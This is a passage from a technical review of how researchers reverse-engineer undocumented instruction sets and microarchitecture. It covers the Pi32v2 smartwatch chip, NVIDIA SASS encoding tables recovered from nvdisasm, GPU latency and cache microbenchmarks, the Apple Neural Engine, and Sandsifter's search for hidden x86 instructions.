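Damien Cauquil of the security company Quarkslab recovered most of the same instruction set, Pi32v2, by hand, which provides a possible standard for comparison. *Rétro-ingénierie d’un micrologiciel pour architecture Pi32v2* (2026) describes this work, done while examining a smartwatch. JieLi's public development kit included a disassembler and enough code to produce a long listing. Cauquil extracted 2,806 variants of an instruction that puts a constant in a register, and combined them with a bitwise AND to find the bits that were always one. The instruction type occupies the top 12 bits of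 the first 16-bit word, but the AND alone could not identify two of those bits because they are always zero. One of the two distinguishes this instruction from a similar one that sets the stack pointer.

Some constants were much harder to find. The instruction `r7 = r1 + 0x2300` does not contain 0x2300, which is 140 shifted left by six places. It stores the lower seven bits of 140 and a code for the shift, and omits the highest bit because it is always one. Cauquil took several hours to work this out. A search for the operand's value, like the one Hayes and colleagues used, would have found no field.

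The whole analysis took about four weeks, compared with two and a half hours for the Faraday program, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Cauquil started from an incomplete Ghidra description that Andrey Grigoryev had first published in 2022, so Aznarez and Borgogno are wrong to say that the chip had no tools. Cauquil also worked out what nearly all the instructions do, although a few remained unclear because JieLi's notation was ambiguous. In a blog post about the watch, Quarkslab says its researchers avoided language models because they expected to lose time correcting errors. This concern seems reasonable, given the misplaced fields in Faraday's first version.

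Cauquil's description also let Ghidra produce readable code, in which Quarkslab found the text "hr_fake" and the calculation behind the blood pressure display. The watch divides a number from another function by 16 and adds the remainder to 110 to get the systolic (upper) pressure. This fits the watch's missing sensors, and such a coherent result would be unlikely if the description of those instructions were badly wrong. Aznarez and Borgogno see the two independent projects as confirmation that their own results are real. But they don't report comparing the two descriptions instruction by instruction, which would have given them an accuracy figure for the JieLi chip.

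## Instruction tables hidden in vendors' own tools

Bit flipping reveals a disassembler's rules one instruction at a time, through the text it prints. To print that text, nvdisasm must contain the rules in some form, and *DocumentSASS*, a GitHub project by the pseudonymous programmer 0xD0GF00D, shows how to extract them. The project recovers two long pieces of text from the tool, one describing how SASS instructions are encoded and the other giving their latencies, the time each instruction takes to produce a result.

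### Capturing the text

0xD0GF00D first tried `strings`, which lists the readable text in a file. This did not find the descriptions, because nvdisasm generates them while it is running, and only for the GPU generation of the file it is disassembling. 0xD0GF00D therefore captured them from memory. DocumentSASS loads a small library that intercepts calls to memcpy, a function programs often use to copy blocks of data, and records the data. It compiles a short program for each GPU generation, runs nvdisasm on each result, and picks the descriptions out of the recorded data.

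redplait (2025), in *nvidia sass disassembler*, took another route and wrote a program to decrypt the descriptions stored in nvdisasm. Version 12 of the tool also compresses them, so redplait had to write a second program for it.

Finding latencies in a disassembler is more surprising than finding encodings, because a disassembler does not need latencies to print an instruction. 0xD0GF00D had expected to find them somewhere in NVIDIA's tools because the compiler needs them to schedule instructions and, when an instruction always takes the same number of cycles, to write the waiting time into the code. NVIDIA probably generates several tools from one description, which would explain why nvdisasm also contains the latencies.

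### One entry, field by field

redplait prints part of the entry for one form of WARPSYNC on Hopper GPUs. This instruction synchronizes the threads of a warp, a group of 32 threads that run together. The entry gives the assembly syntax, then the opcode, then the position of every field. The positions are part of the field names. For example, `BITS_3_14_12_Pg` is a three-bit field in bits 14 to 12 that holds the predicate Pg.

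| Bits | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 and 91 | opcode | 948 in hexadecimal, with bit 91 zero |
| 12–14 | predicate that decides whether the instruction runs | 7, always true |
| 15 | whether to reverse that predicate | 0 |
| 16–23 and 34–81 | a 58-bit constant divided by 4 | 16, for a constant of 64 |
| 85–86 | the modifier COLLECTIVE | 2 |
| 87–89 | a second predicate | 7 |
| 90 | whether to reverse the second predicate | 0 |
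| 102–103 | a setting called `pm_pred` | not used here |
| 105–109 and 122–124 | two scheduling settings, `usched_info` and `batch_t` | chosen by the compiler |
| 110–115 | two fields for signaling that the instruction has finished | 7 in both |
| 116–121 | signals from earlier instructions to wait for | chosen by the compiler |

In this example, the lowest 32 bits are 00107948 in hexadecimal. The last three digits are the opcode, the 7 is the predicate, and the 10 before it is the constant 64 divided by 4, which is 16, or 10 in hexadecimal. In the digits 7221 from the earlier FADD example, 221 is also the opcode and 7 the predicate.

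Dividing the constant by 4 removes two zero bits, so 58 bits fit into 56. These 56 bits are in two separate groups, an arrangement DERIVE could not handle. Here the entry lists both groups.

A lookup table combines the two scheduling settings into one number. One row maps a `batch_t` of 1 and a `usched_info` of 1 to 33, which is 001 00001 in binary, so the first three bits are `batch_t` and the other five are `usched_info`.

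Some field names in the description are misleading. The full name of the field in bit 90 is `BITS_1_90_90_input_reg_sz_32_dist`, which suggests a register size, but the entry uses it to reverse a predicate. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (Ma and He, 2026) describes a similar case in FFMA, whose rounding mode is in a field named `stride`. To interpret a field correctly, a reader has to check what each instruction puts in it.

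### Building a disassembler from the tables

redplait used the descriptions to write a disassembler. It converts each entry into a mask, a pattern that requires a 0 or a 1 in some positions and accepts either in the others. An unknown instruction should then match the mask of the correct entry.

The notation was undocumented, so redplait worked out its rules by experiment. At first redplait filled the fields from the wrong end. Another problem was which modifiers to include in the masks. Leaving them all out gave many instructions the same mask, and including them all made the masks too strict. Eventually redplait found through tests that only values marked with an asterisk, such as COLLECTIVE in the WARPSYNC entry, belong in the mask. The program has to check the others after it finds a match.

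The Hopper description produced 1,529 masks. Comparing every instruction with every mask is slow, so redplait arranged the masks in a decision tree, which tests the bits that best divide the remaining candidates. In one test, this reduced comparisons from 2,767,495 to 3,051.

redplait checked one result against nvdisasm, which printed `LDC R1, c[0x0][0x28]`, an instruction that loads a constant into register 1. The new disassembler found the same register, memory bank and offset. But it could not produce the notation `c[0x0][0x28]`, because the description does not explain how to write such addresses. Some instructions also matched two masks. One fitted both SHR, with 57 fixed bits, and SHF, with 47, and nvdisasm seems to choose the entry with more fixed bits in such cases.

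Ma and He tested their own interpretation of the DocumentSASS text much more thoroughly. They decoded 3.78 million instructions from four GPU generations and separately read the same fields from nvdisasm's output. The two results agreed on every instruction name and on all 30 million field values compared. This is strong evidence that Ma and He understood the description, but weaker evidence about the hardware, because the description and the output both come from nvdisasm.

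### Finding a specification and inferring one

Gai recovered encodings for some of the same GPUs without these tables. Gai's program learns from pairs of assembly text and machine code, and calculates each bit of an instruction as a sum of selected input bits plus a constant, where 1 + 1 = 0. It needs only the disassembler's normal output, so it would still work if NVIDIA removed the descriptions from its tools. It also covers Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

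However, programs use only some of the available instructions. Ma and He's specification for Blackwell has 975 instruction forms, with separate forms for different operand types. The 217 Blackwell programs in their test used only 354 of them. Someone inferring the encodings from those programs would have had no examples of the other 621, although bit flipping might have uncovered some. Many of the 621 belong to graphics hardware that ordinary GPU computing programs do not use.

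Inference can also leave bits unnamed. *Dissecting an Unexplored SASS Control-Code Field* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gai found two instructions with identical text whose encodings differed only in bits 122 and 124. Gai's assembler preserves these bits without interpreting them. In the WARPSYNC entry, they belong to the `batch_t` field, and DocumentSASS lists names for that field's possible values.

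NVIDIA's compiler, ptxas, contains the encodings as well, but as program code. According to the *Methodology* page of an online guide to ptxas, about 4,000 small functions each encode one variety of SASS instruction. They are so similar that the pattern in a few was enough to find the rest. The guide's *sass opcodes* page describes a table of 322 entries with instruction names and markers that divide them by GPU generation. NVIDIA disguised the names with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so FADD becomes SNQQ.

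In both tools, NVIDIA's engineers had already divided the instructions into fields and named the fields. 0xD0GF00D and redplait needed considerable skill to find and interpret this vocabulary, but they did not have to infer it. Their success is therefore not evidence that people can learn an unknown vocabulary from data alone, as researchers try to do when they look for features in a neural network.

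### Running the instructions on real GPUs

A table in nvdisasm shows how the disassembler interprets bits, but the GPU may not accept every instruction the table lists. A mistake in the entry for a rarely used instruction could go unnoticed for years, since few programs would reveal it. Comparing the table with nvdisasm's output, as Ma and He did, cannot detect this kind of mistake.

*EoSS* addressed this by running instructions on real chips. The paper, by Avalos and Rogers with Mathias Payer, is due to appear at the computer architecture conference ASPLOS in 2027. EoSS extracts specifications from NVIDIA's tools, generates valid encodings from them, and inserts the instructions into compiled programs. It also prepares the operands and measures the result, so researchers don't have to write a new test program for each instruction.

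The researchers produced validated instruction sets for seven architectures, from Volta to Blackwell. Each set has between 443 and 1,239 executable instruction classes. As with Ma and He's forms, one instruction name can have several classes.

Running an instruction is especially useful when compilers rarely or never produce it. Avalos and Rogers used EoSS to study ray-tracing instructions, which help calculate the path of light in computer graphics, and to examine undocumented special registers. They also measured timing effects in parts of the GPU that programmers cannot reach through PTX.

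EoSS takes its candidates from NVIDIA's specifications, so it is not designed to find instructions that those specifications omit. Finding them would require a broader search, like the one Domas ran on x86 chips.

### Names without meanings

The names alone revealed little about the `batch_t` field. 0xD0GF00D had them but could only speculate that the field was connected with variable-latency instructions. Wang and colleagues found the field used more than 500,000 times in NVIDIA's own libraries, but never in programs users compile with NVIDIA's standard compiler. They then tested its four settings, EXEMPT, START, TILE and END, on real GPUs.

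EXEMPT affects barriers, points in a program where warps wait for each other. In the test, one warp reached a barrier about 1,000 cycles before another. The first warp's next memory load normally started at cycle 1,083, after the second warp had arrived, but with EXEMPT it started at cycle 39. The other settings control which warp goes first. START gives a warp priority until it reaches END. TILE has no effect alone, but TILE followed by END puts the warp behind the others, an effect that would be hard to guess from the names.

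*NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) filled part of the gap for ordinary instructions. It translates SASS into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers and program analysis tools use. The translation requires a rule for what each instruction does. The researchers based their initial guesses on NVIDIA's short descriptions, the PTX manual and earlier reverse engineering, then tested them with NVIDIA's debugger.

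One example is `IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4`. The similar PTX instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so the SASS instruction should put R7 × R0 + R4 in R0. To check this, the researchers paused a program just before the instruction, put chosen values in the three registers, ran only that instruction and read R0. If an operand was the register that always contains zero, they edited the machine code to use an ordinary register.

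NVLift supports 47 of the 163 instructions on Turing GPUs. These 47 account for 88.39% of the roughly 90 million instructions in 18 NVIDIA libraries, because a few common instructions make up most of the code in programs. They do not include the tensor-core instructions, which multiply small matrices.

Wan and colleagues tested NVLift's correctness by translating 11 GPU programs, recompiling them and comparing their results with those of reference versions. Five passed, and the other six failed because they accessed invalid memory addresses. The researchers suspect errors in how NVLift calculates or loads addresses, or in the data types it assigns to values. They had assumed that compilers would not perform integer arithmetic on floating-point data.

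*CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that that assumption is often wrong. NVIDIA's compiler sometimes puts the integer 4 in a register using HFMA2, an instruction for half-precision floating-point arithmetic. The assembly text contains the constant 2.384185791015625e-07, which has the same bits in that format as the integer 4. The name and operands describe the instruction correctly, but they don't show that the program needs an integer. CuLifter compares how instructions use each value and inserts a conversion where the types conflict. It found more than 1.5 million such conflicts.

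Instructions can also use registers that do not appear in the text. `LDG.E.64 R4, [R2]` loads 64 bits into R4 and R5 from the address held in R2 and R3. One Hopper tensor-core instruction has four register operands but uses 164 registers. Zhao and colleagues had to record these hidden registers for each type of instruction.

CuLifter translated all 11,977 GPU programs in its test set into valid LLVM IR. Of the 3,584 translations that could be checked by running them, 3,452 (96.3%) were correct. That result is much stronger than NVLift's, although about 70% of the translations remain untested. The ROCetta Project instead has a database of instruction semantics for Pascal GPUs, in a format that automated reasoning programs can use.

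A complete account of the semantics would also help people prove GPU programs correct. In *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) proved several PTX programs correct, but had to assume that ptxas translates them correctly. They suggest working with SASS instead to avoid this assumption.

### Apple's Neural Engine

The Apple Neural Engine, a processor for machine learning in iPhones and Macs, has no public instruction set at all. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, investigated it by measuring real chips and by decompiling Apple's software. The guide gives every important claim one of three labels:

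| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Measured | Bryngelson observed it on an Apple chip |
| Decompile-derived | it comes from Apple's compiler, driver, firmware or other system software |
| Predicted | it follows from a model or a table, but Bryngelson has not confirmed it on a chip |

These labels matter because Apple's tables list some operations that the chip does not run. One table includes three-dimensional convolution, and an early stage of the compiler recognizes it, but a later stage fails for every version of the chip. After finding this, Bryngelson counted an operation as supported only if it compiled and ran. By the same standard, the WARPSYNC layout is decompile-derived, and the effect of EXEMPT is measured.

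The guide covers 28 compiler targets, but Bryngelson's measurements come mainly from the M1 and M5 chips. The guide's *Methodology* chapter explains what each technique can miss. For example, decompilation cannot show values the firmware calculates at run time, and a test on one chip does not establish how another generation behaves.

Apple distributes the M1 version of the firmware unencrypted, so Bryngelson could read its 93 commands directly. The names of the chip's individual registers remain unknown. Bryngelson recorded the instructions that write to them, but their addresses change each time a program loads, and the firmware has no table that connects addresses with names.

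## Measuring timing and scheduling rules with microbenchmarks

A disassembler prints the instructions in a program but not how long they take. The latency tables inside nvdisasm come closest to providing this, but they list the latencies assumed in NVIDIA's tools, so engineers who want to know how a GPU behaves have to time it. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a program with the wrong waiting times can also give wrong answers, because the hardware depends on the compiler to specify when an instruction must wait for a value from memory. The MIPS R4000, by contrast, waits automatically.

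### Waiting times in the machine code

Fermi GPUs determined at run time when each instruction could start. Starting with Kepler, the compiler makes many of these decisions in advance and writes them into the machine code.

| Generation | Where the scheduling information is | Bits per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi | nowhere, because the hardware does the scheduling | 0 |
| Kepler | a 64-bit word before every seven instructions | 8 |
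| Maxwell and Pascal | a 64-bit word before every three instructions | 21 |
| Volta and later | inside each 128-bit instruction | 21 |

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a Kepler scheduling word that is 08a088808c8c10bc in hexadecimal. The lowest two bits are zeros and the top six are 000010, which leaves seven groups of eight bits. The lowest group belongs to the first instruction after the word. Subtracting 1f (31 in decimal) from a group gives the minimum number of cycles before the next instruction, except that a group value of 04 means both instructions can start in the same cycle.

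| Instruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, in hexadecimal | 2f | 04 | 23 | 23 | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Wait, in cycles | 16 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Elsewhere, Hayes and colleagues subtract 15 instead of 31 for the earliest Kepler GPUs. That is probably a mistake, because the ordinary codes run from 0x20 to 0x3f, and subtracting 15 would make the shortest wait 17 cycles.

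Maxwell's longer control codes hold more than a cycle count. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (Jia, Maggioni and colleagues, 2018) divides their 21 bits into six fields, which have the same meaning on Maxwell, Pascal and Volta.

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stall count | 4 | how many cycles to wait before the warp's next instruction |
| Yield flag | 1 | whether to prefer another warp next |
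| Write counter | 3 | which counter signals that the result is ready |
| Read counter | 3 | which counter signals that the GPU has read the source registers |
| Wait mask | 6 | which of the six counters this instruction must wait for |
| Reuse flags | 4 | which source registers to keep in a small cache for later instructions |

An addition always takes the same number of cycles, so the compiler uses the stall count. If the addition takes four cycles and the next instruction needs the result, the stall count must be 4. With one unrelated instruction in between, 3 is enough. A load from memory takes an unpredictable number of cycles, so the compiler assigns it one of the six counters instead. The GPU raises the counter when the load starts and lowers it when the value arrives. Instructions that need the value wait until the counter is back at zero.

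Huerta, Abaie Shoushtary and colleagues (2025) tested these rules on Ampere GPUs in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* because they found existing descriptions ambiguous or incomplete. When they set a stall count too low, the program produced wrong results, so the hardware does not check whether the value is ready. They calculate that the compiler's method needs 41 bits of storage per warp, compared with 2,324 for a conventional hardware mechanism.

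### Latency from a chain of instructions

A microbenchmark can measure latency with a chain of instructions in which each needs the result of the one before, so that none can start early. The program reads the GPU's cycle counter before and after the chain. If a chain of n instructions takes T(n) cycles, then

T(n) = n × L + c

where L is the latency and c is the cost of reading the counter. Measuring two lengths, m and n, removes c:

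L = (T(n) − T(m)) / (n − m)

For example, suppose that 100 additions take 2,428 cycles and 200 take 4,828. The extra 100 additions take 2,400 cycles, so the latency is 24 cycles and the fixed overhead c is 28. Someone who timed a single addition without subtracting c would get 52 cycles.

These numbers are close to those for the GT200, a GPU older than Fermi. In *Demystifying GPU Microarchitecture through Microbenchmarking*, Wong, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2010) ran long chains of additions in one thread and measured a latency of 24 cycles per addition. They then ran 512 threads to measure throughput, the number of operations completed per cycle. Each streaming multiprocessor (SM), one of the GPU's processor cores, completed 7.9 additions per cycle, almost one for each of its eight arithmetic units.

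The two measurements imply that six warps should be enough to keep the units busy, since eight units take four cycles to process the 32 threads of a warp and the latency is 24 cycles. NVIDIA's programming guide also recommended six. In the experiment, however, six or seven warps did not quite keep the units fully busy, which suggests that the scheduler was less efficient than the calculation assumes.

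Multiplying two 32-bit integers on the GT200 took 96 cycles, and a multiplication followed by an addition took 120, because the compiler had turned the first operation into four instructions and the second into five. Each instruction took the usual 24 cycles. Wong and colleagues found this by examining the machine code with Decuda. From the timings alone, they could have wrongly concluded that the multiplier was slow.

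### Lowering the stall count until the result is wrong

On newer GPUs, experimenters can use the stall count itself to measure latency. Suppose register R4 contains 0, an addition puts 12 in it, and the next instruction stores R4 in memory. With a large stall count, the program stores 12. The experimenter reruns the program, lowering the count by one each time. If it still stores 12 with a count of 4 but stores 0 with a count of 3, the addition takes four cycles. The old and new values must differ, or the experimenter would not notice that the store had read the register too early.

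Jia and colleagues used this method to compare Volta with Pascal:

| Instruction | Pascal latency, in cycles | Volta latency, in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| FADD, single-precision addition | 6 | 4 |
| HADD2, half-precision addition | 6 | 6 |
| DADD, double-precision addition | 8 | 8 |
| IMAD, integer multiplication and addition | about 86 | 5 |

Pascal has no circuit for IMAD and emulates it, which is why the instruction takes 86 cycles. For instructions with variable latency, such as loads, Jia and colleagues made an instruction of known latency wait for the one being measured, timed the pair, and subtracted the known latency. Jia, Maggioni and colleagues later studied the Turing T4 in *Dissecting the Turing GPU Architecture through Microbenchmarking* (2019).

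The stall-count method can be more reliable than the clock. *CuAsmRL* (He and Yoneki, 2025) found that IADD3, an integer addition, needs a stall count of 4 on the Ampere A100. But timing a sequence of IADD3 instructions between two clock readings gave an average of only 2.6 cycles per instruction. He and Yoneki think the GPU took the second reading before all the additions had finished. Independent additions also overlap, so this test may have measured how often the GPU can start an addition rather than how long one takes. Making the second reading depend on the result of a chain of dependent additions would avoid both problems.

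He and Yoneki also estimated latencies without running any code. NVIDIA's compiler always leaves enough time between an instruction and the first use of its result, so the shortest gap in compiled code is an upper bound on the latency. In one program, the shortest gap for IADD3.X was five cycles, while the microbenchmark gave a latency of four. They used such bounds to train a program that reorders instructions without violating these limits. It made code from the Triton compiler up to 26% faster, and 9% faster on average.

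### Caches and pointer chasing

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. It stores data in blocks called lines and divides its space into sets. A line's address determines its set, and a set with room for three lines is called three-way. Researchers measure caches with pointer chasing. They fill an array in which each element contains the address of the next, so the GPU cannot start a load until the previous one has finished.

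Wong and colleagues illustrate the method with a 384-byte cache that has four sets, three ways and 32-byte lines, so it holds 12 lines. Suppose a load takes 40 cycles if the data is in the cache and 440 if it is not, and a program repeatedly reads one element from each line of an array. An array of 12 lines fits in the cache, but a thirteenth line means one set must hold four lines, one more than it has room for. If the cache always evicts the least recently used line, it will evict each of those four just before the program reads it again. The average load then takes (9 × 40 + 4 × 440) / 13, or about 163 cycles.

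| Lines in the array | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads that miss the cache | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Average latency, in cycles | 40 | 163 | 269 | 360 | 440 |

An experimenter can infer the cache's structure from these averages. The latency starts to rise after 12 lines, so the cache holds 12 lines, or 384 bytes. The latency rises in four steps, so the cache has four sets, and dividing 12 lines among four sets gives three ways.

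An average can conceal what happens to individual loads. Jia and colleagues therefore used a finer version of the test from Mei and Chu (2015), in *Dissecting GPU Memory Hierarchy through Microbenchmarking*, which shows the latency of each load. On Volta, the loads fell into four groups:

| Latency, in cycles | Where the GPU found the data |
|---|---|
| 28 | first-level (L1) cache |
| 193 | second-level (L2) cache |
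| 375 | main memory |
| 1,029 | main memory, after also having to look up the physical address |

Jia and colleagues measured only 121 KiB of L1 cache, where NVIDIA's documentation had led them to expect 128. With less space assigned to the cache, they measured 57 KiB instead of 64 and 25 instead of 32. Error correction did not cause the shortfall, and they suspected that the cache used an unusual rule for evicting lines.

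Eight years later, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same shortfall with a different test in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*. They counted how many lines the cache could hold before it first evicted one for lack of space. On two Hopper GPUs, the memory that the L1 cache shares with other uses came to 249 KiB instead of 256 KiB. An Ampere and an Ada GPU were also 7 KiB short. This test does not depend on which line the cache evicts, so the agreement makes the eviction rule a less likely explanation and suggests that the space is really missing.

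### Sources of error

Instructions also have to come from memory, so the first run of a benchmark is often slow. Wong and colleagues ran each test twice and discarded the first result. One of their tests revealed instruction caches of 8 and 32 KB but missed another of 4 KB, probably because the GPU was fetching instructions before it needed them. They detected the 4 KB cache by making neighboring SMs compete for the 8 KB cache, which slowed the fetches.

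GPUs change their clock speed, so most researchers report cycles instead of seconds. This works well for arithmetic, but main memory has a separate clock. A 300-nanosecond memory access takes 300 cycles on a GPU running at 1 GHz and 450 at 1.5 GHz. Researchers therefore have to control or report the GPU's clock speed to compare memory latencies. Jia and colleagues ran each GPU at its highest graphics clock for some of their comparisons.

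A GPU also has more than one cycle counter. On a Hopper H20, Wang and colleagues found that the counters for two groups of SMs differed by 2,315,338 cycles. Subtracting a reading in one group from a reading in another would therefore not give the elapsed time.

Compilers can also reorder or replace the instructions that a researcher wants to time. On Volta, NVIDIA's compiler tended to insert two-cycle stalls between instructions, which made the smallest cache appear to supply instructions more slowly. Wong and colleagues guarded against compiler changes by checking the compiled code. Wang and colleagues instead wrote their tests directly in SASS, using a version of CuAssembler that they had extended to Hopper. In their tests, each load waits for the previous one, and the final clock reading waits for the last load.

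### Working out the rules behind the timings

Huerta and colleagues often changed one detail of a short program at a time. In one test, they timed two consecutive FFMA instructions. The first instruction and one source of the second always used even-numbered registers, while the second's other two source registers varied. The sequence took five cycles when both were odd, six when one was odd, and seven when both were even. The GPU evidently stores even and odd registers in separate banks, and reading too many from one bank causes a delay. Volta also has two banks, but Jia and colleagues found a delay there only when all three source registers were in the same one. They sped up a small matrix multiplication by 15.4% by choosing registers that avoided these delays.

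To find the scheduler's rule, Huerta and colleagues ran four warps and recorded when each instruction started. The GPU began with the youngest warp and stayed with it as long as it could. When they gave the second instruction of every warp a stall count of 4, the GPU ran two instructions from the youngest warp, two from the next and two from the third, then returned to the youngest. The oldest warp waited until the others had finished. Academic simulators had given priority to the oldest warp instead. The researchers could confirm the youngest-first rule only for warps in the same thread block, a group of warps that the GPU assigns to one SM.

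When several mechanisms would produce the same timings, researchers need a test whose result depends on which mechanism the hardware uses. Wang and colleagues ran such a test on the caches that hold constants. They filled a four-way set with lines A, B, C and D, read A again, and added a fifth line.

| Eviction rule | Line it would evict |
|---|---|
| The line that has been in the cache longest | A |
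| The least recently used line | B |
| A tree-based approximation of least recently used | C |

The GPU evicted C, which matches the tree-based rule. That rule uses three bits. The first points to either the pair A and B or the pair C and D, and each of the other two points to a line within one pair. Reading a line makes the first bit and the bit for that line's pair point away from it. Reading A makes the first bit point to C and D, and that pair's bit points to C because D was read after C.

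The L2 cache of the H20 is divided into slices, and two operations that update data in the same slice delay each other. Wang and colleagues tested all 1,048,576 ordered pairs of 1,024 addresses and found this delay in 12,288 of them. If the addresses were spread evenly, the number of slices would be 1,048,576 / 12,288, or 85.33, which is impossible because it must be a whole number.

They concluded that the GPU first assigns each address to one of 128 groups and then fits the groups into 96 slices. In that case, 64 slices would receive one group each and 32 would receive two. The probability that two addresses collide would be

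64 × (1/128)² + 32 × (2/128)² = 3/256

which is exactly 1 in 85.33. The match is impressive, but it does not prove that there are 96 slices. With 97 slices, of which 67 received one group, 29 received two and one received three, the probability would be the same. Better evidence came from later tests. The researchers measured the latency from 42 SMs to each slice in one half of the cache, and the 48 slices fell into six clusters of eight. They also worked out which address bits select each slice, and the resulting formula reproduced all 12,288 collisions.

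On the same GPU, a load took about 276 cycles from the nearer half of the L2 cache and about 446 from the farther half. A benchmark that did not account for this difference could produce almost any average between the two, depending on where its data was stored.

Research on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is at an earlier stage. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) compares a Blackwell RTX 5080 with a Hopper H100. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) uses pointer chasing to distinguish the levels of memory and examines tensor memory, a new on-chip memory for matrix calculations. Its tests are written in PTX, so NVIDIA's compiler still determines the final instructions. Avalos and Rogers have since timed Blackwell instructions directly in SASS, but Wang and colleagues have not yet extended their cache tests to Blackwell.

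### Predicting the speed of whole programs

A rule that explains a few short tests may fail on ordinary programs. To check, Huerta and colleagues built their findings into Accel-sim, a GPU simulator, and predicted how many cycles 143 benchmarks would take. They measured the error as the average of |predicted − measured| / measured. On an Ampere RTX A6000, the average error fell from 32.22% with the original simulator to 13.98%, and the worst error for a single benchmark fell from 543% to 62%. On a Turing GPU, the average error fell from 26.67% to 19.73%.

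This is good evidence that the model as a whole is closer to the real GPU, but weaker evidence for its individual parts. Huerta and colleagues couldn't determine how the GPU prefetches instructions, so they assumed a simple design and chose the size that gave the lowest error on the same benchmarks. Without prefetching, the error was 56.61%, so the model's accuracy depends heavily on this partly fitted component.

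Huerta and colleagues also tried a version of the model that lets each register bank deliver two values at once and has no register cache. Its average error was 13.38%, slightly lower than that of the design they believe is correct. The alternative did far worse on MaxFlops, a mostly arithmetic benchmark (28.97% error instead of 2.82%), but better on a matrix multiplication (0.97% instead of 9.72%). The evidence for their design therefore comes more from the short register tests than from the average error, and the design doesn't fit even those tests perfectly. They acknowledge that they found no model of register reading that matched every experiment.

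Wang and colleagues added their findings about caches to this improved simulator. Across four Hopper, Ampere and Ada GPUs, the average error fell from 31.69% to 22.24%. For programs whose speed depends heavily on memory, it fell further, from 36.33% to 20.61%, as expected if the new cache model caused the improvement. Their benchmarks include many operations from large language models, which earlier simulator studies had mostly left out. This may partly explain why the starting error was more than twice the 13.98% that Huerta and colleagues had reported.

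## Discovering instructions by executing them

A microbenchmark times an instruction that the experimenter already knows how to write. Engineers can test the chip directly when it has no manual, assembler or disassembler, or when they don't trust the ones that exist. They choose a string of bytes, put known values in the registers and memory, run the bytes, and look at what changed.

The main obstacle is the number of possible tests. An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, so there are 256¹⁵, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, candidates. At a billion per second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Most instructions also have far too many possible inputs to test. Adding two 64-bit registers, for example, involves 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs. Programs that discover instructions therefore have to take shortcuts that can miss some instructions or behaviors.

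### How Sandsifter searches x86

Domas wrote Sandsifter, a program that reduced the x86 search to about 100 million candidates. In his slides, he gives the scan time as one day.

Sandsifter first has to find the length of each candidate without identifying it. It uses pages, the blocks into which a computer divides its memory, each with its own access permissions. Sandsifter puts the first byte of the candidate at the very end of a page that the processor may execute, and the rest on a page that it may not. If the instruction is longer than one byte, the processor tries to fetch the next byte and raises a page fault, an exception that includes the address of the forbidden byte. Sandsifter then moves the candidate back by one byte and tries again. With the bytes 0f 6a 60 6a 79 6d, the faults stop once four bytes are on the executable page, so the instruction is 0f 6a 60 6a. Leichter (2017),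 in *How to find hidden/undocumented instructions*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, points out that the trick is very old.

The page-fault method can find the length of an instruction even if it raises an exception. This includes every instruction that only the operating system may use, since Sandsifter runs as an ordinary program. It would be simpler to execute one instruction and see how far the processor had moved through the program, but the processor does not move forward when an instruction raises an exception. An undefined-opcode exception means that the instruction does not exist, while a general protection exception can mean that it exists but that ordinary programs may not use it. The page-fault method also works for instructions that don't exist. For example, the processor reads all seven bytes of 9a 13 06 5b 80 00 d7 before rejecting them.

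Sandsifter uses instruction lengths to skip most candidates, a method Domas calls tunneling. It repeatedly increments the last byte of an instruction. If the length or the exception changes, it continues from the new last byte. After trying all 256 values of a byte, it moves to the previous byte.

| Candidate | Length in bytes | What Sandsifter does next |
|---|---|---|
| 00 00 | 2 | increases the second byte |
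| 00 03 | 2 | increases the second byte |
| 00 04 00 | 3 | increases the third byte, because the length has changed |
| 00 04 05 00 00 00 00 | 7 | increases the seventh byte, because the length has changed again |
| 00 04 05 00 00 00 01 | 7 | increases the seventh byte |

The last four bytes of the seven-byte instruction are a constant, whose value does not affect the instruction's length. Sandsifter tries about 4 × 256 = 1,024 values for it instead of all 4.3 billion.

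This shortcut can skip real instructions. *libLISA* (Craaijo, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2024), a paper about a later tool, gives a hypothetical example in which every byte pair from 1b 00 to 1c ff is invalid except 1c 05. After trying 1b 00 to 1b ff without seeing any change, a tunneling search starts increasing the first byte instead of the second. It goes from 1c 00 straight to 1d 00 and misses 1c 05.

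### Deciding what is undocumented

Executing an instruction shows that it exists, but not whether it is documented, so Sandsifter compares its results with those of Capstone, a disassembler. If the chip accepts an instruction that Capstone does not recognize, the instruction is probably undocumented. If Capstone reports a different instruction length than the chip does, Capstone probably has a bug. Domas then checked the results by hand.

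Domas tested nine processors and found undocumented instructions in chips from Intel, AMD and VIA. For example, the byte strings db e0 and db e1 executed on one Intel chip, one AMD chip and two VIA chips, although he could not find them in the opcode tables. The comparison also revealed mistakes in the disassemblers, nearly all of which misread certain 64-bit jumps that start with the byte 66. They decoded a two-byte operand, which is correct for AMD processors, but Intel processors read four bytes.

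Even a careful search of the manuals can miss an instruction. In *sail-x86*, a machine-readable model of x86-64, Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) found three obsolete floating-point instructions that their chips executed with no effect. Intel's instruction reference omits them, but a different volume mentions them under the heading "Obsolete Instructions and Undefined Opcodes." Two of the three are probably `db e0` and `db e1`, instructions for Intel's 8087 math coprocessor. If so, Domas had found obsolete instructions that Intel had not kept secret.

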